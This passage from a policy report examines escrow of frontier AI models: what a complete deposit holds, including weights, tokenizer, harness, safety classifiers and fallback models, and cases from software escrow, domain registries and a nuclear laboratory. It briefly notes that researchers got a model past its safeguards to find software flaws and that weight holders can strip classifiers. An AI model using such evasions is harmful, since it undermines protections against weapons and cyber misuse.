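The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker, publicly available models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also call the stated reason exaggerated. Within a week, according to the German Marshall Fund, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

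On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic announced the same day that those organisations had access again. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about Glasswing's other partners, including those abroad. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, which it had trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It does not mention any change to the weights. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In effect, the depositor's government had a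 say in what the classifier blocks.

An escrow agreement would have to specify whether an interruption like this counts as a cut-off. If the agreement released the deposit after 14 days without service, the recipient would have received the weights on 26 June, four days before the order ended, and nobody could have taken them back. A 30-day wait would have prevented the release, but in a real cut-off it would leave the recipient's cyber defenders without the model for up to a month.

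### Scores "with fallback"

Many published scores for Fable 5 include answers from a different model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, lists its result as Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 as fallback". When the classifiers flagged a question, Opus 4.8 answered it, and the answer counted towards Fable 5's score. The share varies by test:

| Model and test | Answered by a fallback model |
|---|---|
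| Fable 5, Intelligence Index (a composite of ten tests) | About 8% of tasks |
| Fable 5, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 9% of tasks |
| Fable 5, GDPval-AA (office work) | 2% of tasks |
| Fable 5.1, Intelligence Index | About 4% of output tokens |

Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Opus 4.8 scored a little over 7 points less. Substituting Opus 4.8 on the 9% of questions that were flagged therefore probably lowered the score by well under a point, assuming those questions were typical.

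The fallback model can contribute much of the score on science questions. Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and at 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. If both figures come from one run, Opus 4.8 supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher score.

The two models' results are harder to separate on long tasks, because the switch to Opus 4.8 can happen midway. On Agents' Last Exam, another test *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* covers, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks Opus 4.8 took over, for a combined 22.0%. The same article reports that the safeguards stopped about 35% of tasks, but if Opus 4.8 had taken over that many, the combined score would be 21.0%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and takeovers differently.

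Reproducing a score with fallback therefore requires the main model, the classifiers in use on the day of the test, and the fallback model. Without the fallback model, a recipient's copy would refuse questions that the live service answered, and its GPQA Diamond score could fall from 93% to about 56%. A copy missing both the classifiers and the fallback model would answer every question itself and, judging by Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, would probably match or beat the published score. A recipient who checked only the score would then wrongly conclude that the deposit was complete.

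Later versions need more models. For Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Artificial Analysis used Anthropic's default setting, which sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 or the newer Opus 5. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that Fable 5.2 still sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 has its own classifiers and fallbacks, though not for biology and chemistry. A faithful copy of Fable 5.1's service could therefore require three sets of model weights and the rules for routing requests among them.

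### Whether to deposit the classifiers

A depositor has a strong reason to include the classifiers, because without them the recipient gets more than the public product ever offered. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to build new biological or chemical weapons, and it lists theft of the weights among the ways a hostile state might get that help. A recipient would also want some protection, because its staff could misuse the model and outsiders could steal staff accounts.

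If the classifiers must stay on in the deposited model, the depositor's policy continues to govern the recipient even after the depositor has broken its promise. The classifiers might also block the work the guarantee was meant to protect. ENISA wanted Mythos to find flaws in European software before attackers did. A deposit configured like Fable 5 in June would have sent that work to Opus 4.8, which was still available. The agreement should therefore specify the configuration the recipient had before the cut-off, because naming the weights doesn't specify which classifiers are on.

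The case for keeping a classifier on also differs by subject:

| Classifier | Its purpose in the live service | The case for keeping it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Prevent help with weapons | Strong, because the danger to other countries is the same whoever runs the model |
| Cybersecurity | Prevent attacks on software | Depends on whether the recipient previously had Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
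| Distillation | Stop others from copying the model's abilities | Weak against a recipient that already has the weights |
| Frontier development | Avoid speeding up rival developers | Strong if the recipient promised not to build frontier models |

Anthropic's classifier complicates the last row. It targets work on distributed training systems and AI chip design, among other things. If a recipient asked the model to help move its own deposit to new hardware, the classifier might block the request.

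Any such rule is also hard to enforce, since a recipient that holds the weights can remove the safeguards. Enforcing a promise to keep the classifiers on would require inspections or hardware controlled by someone else. Without either, depositing the classifiers would help responsible recipients but do little to restrain others. Depositors may also worry that a copy outside their control would help people study the live service's weak points. But a recipient without classifiers would have to build its own or rely only on the refusals the model learned in training.

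### Who changes the settings afterwards

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a London security think tank, asks who sets the tiers of access to frontier models, by what published criteria, and what recourse excluded users have. In the live service, the developer sets the tiers, under pressure from its government. An escrow agreement could assign that power differently. For example, the classifiers could start with the thresholds the live service used, and a named body in the recipient state could relax them for particular groups, as Anthropic does for its partners. For biology, the parties might require the escrow holder's consent to any change.

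The thresholds are easy to change because each is a number. Changing one makes a classifier let more or less of everything through, but doesn't enable it to make new distinctions. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in more fundamental ways three times in the model's first two months, on 11 June, 1 July and 7 August.

The August change to Fable 5's biology classifier took a lot of work. The model had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so people who asked about their lab results got the older model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, then produced new training data and retrained it. Fallbacks on biology fell by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, by then Opus 5,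 so the company says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology. A recipient with a June copy would have the original classifier indefinitely, and raising its threshold would let through questions about toxins as well as cholesterol.

Some improvements to classifiers come from changes in policy. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards wrongly block 60% fewer requests, in part because they now let the model find software flaws, though not develop attacks from them. A recipient could make such a policy change without waiting for a more accurate classifier, but only if the deposit includes the written rules, the training data and the code to retrain the classifier. The training data includes examples of harmful exchanges, which a depositor may be reluctant to share.

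Classifiers also become less effective as people find ways around them. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for weaknesses, is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock, and uses the traffic it keeps for 30 days to spot new evasion methods. A ministry could not do all this, though with a few hundred known users it would face fewer attempts. It could at least keep its own records. Anthropic has announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores business customers' monitoring data on cloud infrastructure they control, and a depositor could include similar software.

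If the recipient trains the main model further, its activations shift, and the probe may start to miss requests it used to flag. The recipient would then have to retest the probe and perhaps refit it, using the harmful examples that the depositor was reluctant to hand over.

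## How software and models are handed over today

Companies have put software into escrow for decades, and the operators of many internet domains must do the same with their databases. Microsoft has promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to suspend its services. In 2025 OpenAI brought the weights of a reasoning model into a nuclear weapons laboratory and installed them on a computer with no connection to the internet. The people involved had to decide what to hand over, what to leave out and who would check it, though none of these is an escrow of a frontier model.

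### Source code in escrow

A company that licenses business software usually receives a compiled program that it can run but cannot easily read or change, because the supplier keeps the source code. Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits the source code with a firm that releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the terms used by NCC, a British escrow firm, give the supplier 30 days to make the deposit and let the parties decide how thoroughly NCC will test it.

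When the supplier fails, such a customer can usually keep running the program on its own machines, whereas a state cut off from a hosted model has nothing running. The escrow therefore only has to let the customer repair and change the program, which is the last of the four standards for a deposit.

Escrow firms check deposits at several levels and charge more for the deeper ones. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* lists a free check that the files are readable and free of viruses, and that any required passwords are included. A file listing costs $295, a deposit analysis $1,095 and a trial build at least $2,995. A competitor, Escode, sells similar services and also lets customers choose where the build takes place. The table combines the two firms' services.

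| Check | What the tester does | What it should find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| File listing | Records each file's name, size, type and checksum | Files that have changed, or that an agreed list includes and the deposit lacks | Anything the agreed list omits |
| Deposit review | Opens every file and looks through the documentation and outside components | Damaged or locked files, missing manuals | Files that open properly but are the wrong ones |
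| Witnessed build | Watches the supplier compile the program on the supplier's machines | Source code that does not compile | Parts that happen to be on those machines already |
| Independent build | Compiles the program in a new, clean environment | Missing parts, scripts and instructions | Faults that appear only in use |
| Binary comparison | Compares the new program with the one the customer runs | Source code for the wrong version | Servers, data and settings around the program |
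| Test plan | Sets up a full working environment and runs the customer's tests | Missing settings and services | Whatever the tests do not exercise |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If the file changes, so does the code, but a matching checksum doesn't show that the right file was deposited. Escode's *Deposit Review* includes checking the deposit against a bill of materials, an itemised list like a manifest, but only if the supplier provides one.

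Suppose a port authority licenses a program that assigns ships to berths. The program calculates tides with a library that one of the supplier's programmers installed years ago and forgot, so the library is missing from the escrow deposit. The file listing shows 4,000 files, all intact. A reviewer might notice that the code calls a missing library, but could easily overlook it. In a witnessed build the program compiles, because the library is on the supplier's machine. Escode's *Standard Build Verification* has a consultant audit that machine and list its outside components, so a careful consultant could still catch the omission. An independent build would stop with an error because it uses a machine without the library.

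Escode says its *Independent Build Verification* rebuilds the software without the supplier's involvement, but it asks the supplier for a technical contact who can give remote support if needed. The consultant records every fix so that the next person can repeat it. But a deposit that passed with the supplier's help has not passed the test a recipient would face after being cut off from the supplier. The supplier should add each answer to the deposit, and the tester should then start again from scratch without the supplier's help.

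Kimi K2's published files would probably have passed an independent build, because they loaded in vLLM and the failed tool calls appeared only in use. A binary comparison would have been impossible, because users of a hosted model have its answers but no program to compare with the rebuilt one.

### How often deposits turn out to be unusable

The best-known figures on incomplete escrow deposits come from Iron Mountain, a records-storage company that also ran an escrow business. SCL's *Shoring-up Escrow* (2009), an article by a solicitor and former software engineer, quotes the company's 2007 statistics, in which 97.4% of the deposits analysed were incomplete and 74% needed more input from the developer before anyone could compile them. Iron Mountain's *Enterprise escrow best practices report* gives a different figure, with over 76% of deposits incomplete and therefore in need of the developer's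 help.

There is some reason to doubt these numbers. Iron Mountain sold the analysis, so it gained from alarming results. It counted only the deposits sent for analysis, which may have been better or worse than the rest. "Incomplete" could also mean anything from a missing manual to missing code. The figure of about three-quarters is more informative because it describes deposits from which an engineer could not build the program without asking its author. The two documents roughly agree on that figure. Both are old, though, and programmers now use tools that list and fetch a program's components automatically.

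Independent evidence is scarce, but the CISPA team found that many machine-learning repositories also lacked a list of the software they needed, even though their authors had published the code for others to use and had no reason to hide anything.

Court cases help less, because few escrow disputes reach a court. In one that did, the video-on-demand company FilmFlex sought the software for a platform that it licensed from Piksel. NIPC Law's *An Escrow Case at Last* (2015) quotes the clause listing what the deposit had to contain: Piksel's own materials, materials for the platform, third-party software "other than off the shelf software", and the source control database, which records every change to the code. According to *Source code escrow does it work*, a commentary by the law firm Fieldfisher, Piksel raised several arguments against release, but the courts allowed the release after looking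 at the contract and the facts. Because the dispute was over whether FilmFlex could have the software, the case supports the view that a court will enforce a clear release clause, but it is little evidence of whether released code works.

The clause is still a useful template, though it needs some changes. A source control database would have helped an engineer decide whether Anthropic's December 2024 workaround was safe to delete, since programmers normally record a reason with each change. The exception for off-the-shelf software would be dangerous in a model escrow because it would exempt vLLM, PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries, whose exact versions matter.

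Some parts may be missing from a deposit because the supplier has no right to include them. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* gives the example of a word processor whose spell checker belongs to another company. The supplier may not have the spell checker's source code, or may not have permission to pass it on. Checking the deposit later cannot fix this, so the supplier has to negotiate the right when it buys the component.

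Even a perfect deposit needs people who can use it. The SCL article says many companies hired an outside developer because they lacked the time or skills to write software themselves. They would struggle to understand and change someone else's code, which the article calls the main weakness of source code escrow. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, doubted that most customers needed escrow, partly because releases were infrequent, and criticized the limits on escrow agents' liability. Because of those limits, a customer may recover little of its loss if an agent overlooks a gap.

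### What firms sell as AI escrow

Escrow firms have begun to advertise services for AI. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* lists five layers: the application's code, the models, their deployments, the agents and prompts, and the workflows that connect them to a customer's business. Codekeeper copies these into storage every day and checks once a month which of the agreed layers are present. The service costs $599 a month, or $1,019 a month with up to four trial rebuilds a year. The firm's own AI agents carry out the rebuilds.

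Codekeeper tells customers that if they recover the code alone, "you get a different AI". The advice is sound, but its headings don't make clear where a tokenizer, a kernel or a safety classifier belongs. The monthly check covers the layers named in the agreement, so it would not detect that a part left out of the agreement was missing.

The bigger gap is that the deposit can leave out the model itself. Codekeeper displays the names of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under "models", but says a customer can't deposit the weights of a model it uses through a provider. For a business built on Claude, the deposit would hold prompts, deployment settings and access details. Once Anthropic stopped the service, the access details would be useless and the prompts would have to work with another model.

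Codekeeper also has a service, starting at $1,799 a month, that keeps a failed provider's GPU hosting paid for and running while the customer recovers. This helps when a provider goes bankrupt and its servers would keep running if somebody paid the bill. It wouldn't have helped during the suspension of June 2026, when Anthropic could still pay for its servers.

### Domain names and the fixed list

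Internet domain registries have gone much further towards defining a complete deposit. A registry runs a top-level domain such as .com and keeps a database of its names, their holders and the servers that answer queries about them. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, requires the registries of generic domains (those that do not belong to a country) to deposit this data with an escrow agent.

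*Registry Data Escrow Specification* (Lozano, 2020), published as RFC 8909 by the internet's main technical standards body, sets out the common format. A deposit contains the minimum data another organisation would need to resume the service if the registry fails and is "unable or unwilling" to arrange an orderly transfer. Because it allows for a registry that is unwilling to hand over, this arrangement is closer to model escrow than one that only insures against bankruptcy.

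A companion standard, *Domain Name Registration Data (DNRD) Objects Mapping* (RFC 9022; Lozano, Gould and Thippeswamy, 2021), lists the kinds of record a deposit may hold, including domain names, the computers that serve them, contacts, the registrars that sell names to the public, and names the registry has reserved. Each kind of record has set fields, some compulsory, and a policy record can make optional fields compulsory for a particular registry. A header gives the number of records of each kind at a stated moment. The depositor can attach a checksum to each data file, and the standard includes an extended verification process for the escrow agent.

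For example, suppose a small registry's header lists totals of three domain names, two contacts and one registrar. The agent's program finds only two names in the file, so one is missing. The record for `crane.port` gives its holder as contact C3, but the file contains only contacts C1 and C2, so either the reference is wrong or a contact is missing. The record for `quay.port` has an empty registrar field, which is compulsory. The program can report all three faults without understanding domain names, and nobody has to rebuild the registry to find them.

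An inspector cannot check that a source code deposit is complete by counting its files, because nobody can tell in advance how many files a program should have. A model's weight file lists its arrays, and an engine will usually not load the file if one is missing. But no list covers the system prompt, the Enforcer or the step that renames old tool-call identifiers, so an inspector could not tell by counting that one of these was missing.

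The registry's method also has a limit. The depositor supplies both the records and the count, so a registry that left a name out of both would pass. Outsiders could catch the omission, because the name's holder and registrar know that it exists, and ICANN also requires registrars to deposit their own data. A model's users have no comparable knowledge of what runs inside the developer's service.

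Lozano's format also handles changes over time. Every deposit has a watermark, the moment that all its data should reflect. A full deposit contains everything, a differential deposit contains what has changed since the previous deposit of any kind, and an incremental deposit contains what has changed since the last full one. Suppose a registry sends a full deposit on Sunday and differential ones on the following days. If Wednesday's fails the agent's check, Thursday's can't be used until the registry resends Wednesday's. The format has a counter for such resends. With incremental deposits, the agent would need only Sunday's full deposit and the latest incremental one.

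A released model's weights don't change but its harness does, so a depositor could send the weights once and then send changes to the harness as they happen. A watermark, meaning a single date that the whole deposit reflects, would keep the deposit from combining a chat template from July with an engine from September that were each correct on their own dates but never used together.

Lozano forbids domain registries from depositing login credentials and excludes temporary items that the new operator can create for itself, such as the private keys that sign a domain's records. A model deposit could follow the same rule by omitting the prompt cache, which an engine rebuilds as it works, and passwords for search services, since the recipient would need its own accounts. The depositor would need to be careful about what counts as temporary, though, because DeepSeek's Engram tables are easy to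 mistake for a cache but no recipient could recreate them.

The deposit also leaves out the registry's software, servers and staff. The specification can omit them because the deposit goes to someone who already runs a registry or can hire one. All registries do much the same job, so any of them can load another's records. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a recipient that already served large open-weight models. It would have the chips, the engineers and perhaps the right inference engine, but it would not have worked with the sealed model's format before.

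### Microsoft's copies in Switzerland

On 30 April 2025, during a trade dispute between the United States and the European Union, Microsoft promised its European customers that it would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. If a court required it to suspend them, European partners would take over. To make that possible, Microsoft would store back-up copies of its code in "a secure repository in Switzerland" and give the partners the legal rights to use it.

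The legal rights in the promise are valuable because a partner that used the code without a licence could be sued. But Microsoft doesn't say in the announcement which products' code it will store, whether the copies will include build tools, settings and documentation, how often it will renew them, or who will run the repository. If Microsoft runs it, the arrangement is a back-up with a licence rather than an escrow, because no independent party holds the code. The promise also covers "our code", which may not include the weights of the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its cloud.

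The condition for using the code is also narrow. Microsoft's announcement refers to being required "by a court" to suspend services, but a government department issued the order that stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If Microsoft received a similar order, the announcement's wording might leave customers without service until the lawsuit ended and the partners could use the repository. The contracts may be clearer, but Microsoft has not published them with the announcement.

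Progress since then is hard to measure. In February 2026 Microsoft's Swiss subsidiary still described the repository in the future tense ("We will store back-up copies"). Two months later Microsoft's European executives Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel reviewed the commitments in *One year on*. They wrote that the promise to go to court was now binding in contracts with European governments and the European Commission, and described a partnership with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, to keep services going in a crisis. They did not mention the Swiss repository.

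In 2025 Microsoft also said it would hire an independent auditor to verify its European commitments, but the review reports no audit. Governments can inspect some of Microsoft's source code in secure reading rooms, including one in Ireland. An inspector there could look for hidden weaknesses in the code, but finding out whether a partner could build and run it would take something like an independent build.

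Today's arrangements are most convincing on skills. In France, Microsoft's services run on Bleu, a platform under French control owned by the consultancy Capgemini and the telecoms company Orange. Delos is setting up a similar platform for the German public sector, with German staff. People who operate Microsoft's software every day would be far better prepared to continue without the company than a recipient opening the code for the first time. But they might not know how to write the software, and if attackers found a new flaw, they would have to fix it themselves in millions of lines of unfamiliar code.

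### o3 on a classified supercomputer

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains nuclear weapons for the United States, agreed in January 2025 to run one of OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft would install the model and that two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

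Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 report by Joshua Keating, describes the delivery. In May 2025, OpenAI's representatives arrived under armed guard with the weights of its o3 model in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet. Scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. By late August the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network so that scientists could use it for weapons research.

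Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, each of which joins an NVIDIA GPU to a general-purpose processor, and 920 superchips that contain only general-purpose processors (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). It has more than fourteen times as many GPUs as the smallest combination of prefill and decode machines that DeepSeek described, which has 176, though Venado also runs other work. The general-purpose processors are Arm chips, which can't directly run programs compiled for Intel or AMD machines. Whoever installed o3 therefore needed an Arm version of the serving software and couldn't simply copy it from an ordinary data centre.

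The public accounts contain almost nothing about that software. Keating describes the briefcases as holding weights, so somebody must also have supplied the programs to run them. Neither the laboratory's announcement nor Keating's report names the engine, gives the number of chips the model uses, or mentions a system prompt, tools or safety classifiers. They also leave open whether laboratory staff can read the weights or only send requests, who installs updates, and whether OpenAI can take its copy back. Some of this is probably secret for good reasons.

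According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, OpenAI said that its own researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories used its models and advise on safety. OpenAI can't watch traffic on a classified network from outside, so these reviews may partly replace the monitoring it does on its public service. The arrangement probably also gives the laboratories someone who knows the model to contact when something goes wrong.

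The installation is therefore good evidence that a leading model can run on a customer's own hardware, beyond the reach of the developer's data centres, but weak evidence that a customer could keep one running alone, because OpenAI was a willing supplier and its own government was the customer. A test closer to escrow would be to bar OpenAI's staff from the installation for a month and record what failed.

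Users at Los Alamos quickly came to rely on such a system. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, told Keating, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Venado's move to the classified network also cut off several unclassified research projects, even though the machine was working perfectly. An escrow agreement that names a ministry as the recipient should state whether universities and companies in the same country may also use the released copy.

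### A disconnected product

Microsoft publishes more about Azure Local, a product for customers who want no connection to its cloud. It runs some of Microsoft's cloud services on machines in the customer's own building or at a local partner's, and can work fully disconnected. It supports installations of up to hundreds of servers and recent NVIDIA GPUs. Microsoft says its office software in this form includes servers for email, shared documents, and calls and messages. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel add that AI models can run fully disconnected, though they do not name any.

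Buyers of Azure Local know what they are getting, but public documents don't show whether the same is true of o3 at Los Alamos. Azure Local buyers do get less than Microsoft's cloud customers. Microsoft promises its cloud customers "the full innovation pace of the public cloud" and tells buyers of the disconnected version that certain limitations apply. The office products on the list are the kind that organisations installed on their own servers before cloud services existed. This is fair when customers choose the product knowingly. In an escrow, the same arrangement would mean promising the live service but depositing a reduced version of it.

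Azure Local and Venado have an advantage over the Swiss repository and source code in a vault because people use them. They find missing parts during normal work, while the supplier is still willing to help. With a sealed copy, they may find them only after the relationship has broken down. However, the supplier gives up some control at the start, before anyone has broken the agreement. OpenAI accepted this for an American weapons laboratory with armed guards. It would be much harder to accept for a foreign government, because the developer would have to worry about theft, misuse and its own country's export rules. A partner that already runs the service under a local contract, as Bleu does, lies somewhere between the two.

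Hardware also wears out, a problem that appears sooner when a model is in use than when it is kept as a sealed copy. Keating reports that a supercomputer at Los Alamos now lasts about three to five years, down from five or six. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) announces the laboratory's next two machines, Mission and Vision, which will use NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin chips. If the laboratory wants to run OpenAI's models on them, somebody will have to adapt the serving software again, including any kernels written for Venado's Hopper GPUs. Los Alamos can ask OpenAI to do this, but a recipient whose supplier had cut it off would have to do the work itself within a few years.

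## What a complete deposit contains

The cases so far show most of what a deposit needs, because in nearly all of them people had the right weights but lacked something else they needed.

### The list

The table shortens the four standards to "load", "match" (reproduce the reference outputs), "deploy" (reach the deployed capability at a usable speed and cost) and "maintain". The entries on rebuilding are for a recipient that already serves large open-weight models and has everything else in the deposit. These entries, and those on how often things change, are judgements drawn from the cases.

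| Component | What fails without it | Needed to | Could the recipient rebuild it? | Owner | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing runs | Do all four | No | Depositor | Fixed for each release |
| Tokenizer | The model reads nonsense | Do all four | Hardly; the weights do not record which text each token stands for | Depositor | Fixed at training |
| Chat template and reply parser | Tool calls fail, and private reasoning can leak | Match, deploy | Yes, from recorded token sequences | Depositor, sometimes the engine's makers | Several fixes in the first weeks |
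| Model code | The arrays load but the calculation is wrong | Do all four | Sometimes, by trial against reference outputs | Depositor | Rarely |
| Number format | The engine cannot unpack the weights, or the recipient rounds them differently | Load, match, deploy | The unpacking code, yes; the developer's own rounding, no | Often a public standard | Rarely |
| Engine with pinned dependencies | Hidden defaults lower the scores | Do all four | Yes, from a public engine | Open-source projects, chip makers, depositor | Every few weeks |
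| Kernels for the recipient's chips | The copy is slow or needs more memory | Deploy, maintain | Yes, with scarce specialists | Depositor, chip makers | With each chip generation |
| Sampling settings | Long answers go wrong more often | Match, deploy | By trial against reference outputs | Depositor | With each version and mode |
| Service-side processing | Requests fail that the live service handled | Deploy | Easily, once somebody knows that the step exists | Depositor | Often, without notice |
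| System prompts and tool definitions | The model lacks the date, its tools and its standing orders | Deploy | A rough version | Depositor, or the customer for its own | Every few days or weeks |
| Harness | The model cannot use tools or keep its place in a long job | Deploy | Yes for ordinary work; private memory features are harder | Depositor or another company | Every few days or weeks |
| Safety classifiers | The copy answers requests that the live service blocked | Deploy | Slowly, and only with harmful examples to train on | Depositor | Every month or two |
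| Companion models | Text comes more slowly, or the copy refuses where a fallback model used to answer | Deploy | A draft model, yes; a fallback model, only by substitution | Depositor | With each release |
| Reference outputs | Nobody can tell a faulty copy from a good one | Match, maintain | No | Depositor, and customers for their own data | Whenever a row above changes |
| Operating instructions | Engineers have to guess the settings | Deploy, maintain | Slowly, by experiment | Depositor | With the engine |
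| Source code, build tools and fine-tuning code | The first change of chip can end the service | Maintain | In part | Depositor, open-source projects | With the engine |
| Licences | The recipient can run the copy but may not do so lawfully | Do all four, in law | No; the owners have to agree | Depositor and third parties | On renewal, or when a part changes |

Service-side processing is the item a deposit is most likely to omit. The vLLM engineer, for example, had to learn from Moonshot's staff that their service renames old tool-call identifiers. To find such steps, a depositor would do better to follow a sample of real requests through its service and record every program that handles them. A list of its files will not show these steps.

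The last column shows how soon a deposit made on release day would go out of date. A recipient could accept an old system prompt as long as the rest of the deposit, including the reference outputs, has the same watermark.

### Sorting the components

An item must be in the deposit if only the depositor has it and nobody could recreate it from the remaining items in the time the recipient can wait. The weights come first, including those of the classifiers, the fallback model and learned lookup tables such as DeepSeek's Engram. The deposit also needs the tokenizer, the model code, the sampling settings, the reference outputs, the list of service-side steps, the licences and the chat template. A recipient might work out the chat template from recorded tokens, but the file is tiny, and every tool call would fail until they did.

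The recipient could rebuild other items with effort, including the harness, the system prompts, the draft model, the operating instructions and the kernels. It could also assemble the engine from public software if it knew the model's architecture. The deposit should still include all of these. Omitting the harness, for example, saves the depositor almost nothing but delays the recipient by weeks when it can least spare them. Knowing which items can be rebuilt is useful in negotiation, because a recipient that has to give something up should give up a kernel's source code before a table of tokens.

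A depositor can't hand over live services, hardware or what its staff know, but the agreement can provide for each:

- For live services, the recipient can hold its own contracts with a search company, or keep a dated copy of the sources its agents use most.
- For hardware, the agreement can name the exact chips, and the recipient can buy them before any export controls apply.
- For staff knowledge, written instructions help, but rehearsal helps more. Engineers from the recipient could install an older model of the same family under the depositor's eye, and then do it again alone.

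### Removing one item at a time

Suppose the port authority's government receives a deposit that fills every row of the table and installs it on chips it already owns. The copy gives the correct answer to the certificate question, 43 days. The engineers then remove each item in turn, note what changes and put it back. The recovery times are rough guesses.

| Item removed | The certificate question | Other work | Recovery |
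|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Gibberish | Gibberish | Probably never |
| Chat template | Fluent text, perhaps with no lookup | Tool calls fail | Days |
| Harness | No lookup | No agent can run | Weeks |
| System prompt | A guess, or an admission that it lacks the date | Answers differ in tone and length | An hour for a rough version |
| Sampling settings | 43 days | Long jobs fail more often | Days |
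| Service-side processing | 43 days | Conversations begun on another company's model fail | An afternoon, once somebody finds the cause |
| Safety classifiers | 43 days | Misuse goes unscreened | Months |
| Draft model | 43 days, a little later | Every user waits longer | Weeks |
| Reference outputs | 43 days | Engineers cannot say whether a later fault is new | Never |
| Licences | 43 days | An owner can sue | As long as the owner likes |

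The answer stays right in six of the ten rows, so a successful demonstration is weak evidence that the deposit is complete. The test also distinguishes how soon a gap shows from how hard it is to fill. A copy without the system prompt fails the first question anyone asks, but an engineer can fix that within a few hours. If the reference outputs are missing, nothing looks wrong for months, and by then nobody can recreate them.

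Removing items one at a time also makes the deposit look sturdier than it is, because one item can often be used to rebuild another. The recipient can recover a lost chat template from recorded token sequences, but not if the recordings are missing too. The 17 rows make 136 pairs, which is too many to test by hand. An escrow holder with little money for checking should test the pairs that include the reference outputs, because repairing three other rows depends on those recordings.

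### Openness frameworks

A depositor can start from several published schemes that list the parts of a model, though none was designed for a sealed copy.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) rates public model releases using 17 components and three classes. Class III, the entry level, requires the architecture, the final weights and some documents. Class II adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, and Class I adds the training data and intermediate versions of the weights.

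Tokenizers appear only in a list of supporting tools that a Class II release "should" include. A release could therefore earn the Class III badge without a tokenizer and fail even the lowest standard for a deposit. Class III does require the final optimiser state, the running averages that let a training program resume where it stopped. Adam, a common training method, keeps two such numbers per weight. At 32 bits each, they would take up 8,000 GB for a model with a trillion weights, and the model doesn't use them to answer questions.

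The framework's inventory file lists only components that the producer has released under an open licence, so a proprietary deposit would yield an empty inventory. The producer also assigns its own class and relies on the public to dispute mistakes, but the public can't inspect a sealed deposit. One clause is still worth borrowing. White and colleagues say the inference code must include everything needed to replicate the benchmark results in full. For GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the clause would cover the Provider Adapter and OpenAI's compaction as well as the weights.

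*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, builds on 11 of the components in the Model Openness Framework, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). It requires the weights, detailed information about the training data, and the complete source code used to train and run the system. Its examples of that code include tokenizers, inference code and architecture, so a release that meets the definition would be closer to a working system than a Class III release.

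The Open Source AI Definition doesn't mention chat templates, system prompts, kernels or classifiers, although some of them could arguably count as code that runs the system. Its purpose is also nearly the opposite of a depositor's. An open-source system must let anyone use it for any purpose and share it, while a depositor will usually want the recipient to promise not to share the copy. A complete deposit could fail the definition because of that promise alone.

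### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Companies use it mainly to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two most widely used formats relevant to AI are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) finds that existing software standards don't capture the full complexity of AI systems, and reports calls to extend them.

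CycloneDX can describe some of what a complete deposit contains. Its version 1.7, which Ecma International adopted as *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), covers hardware, services and machine-learning models as well as software. The *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (OWASP CycloneDX, March 2026) recommends listing tokenizers and chat templates as separate components and shows how to identify a particular quantized file among several. CycloneDX can also record the container, libraries and GPUs used in a training run, including version numbers. A depositor could describe its serving software in the same way.

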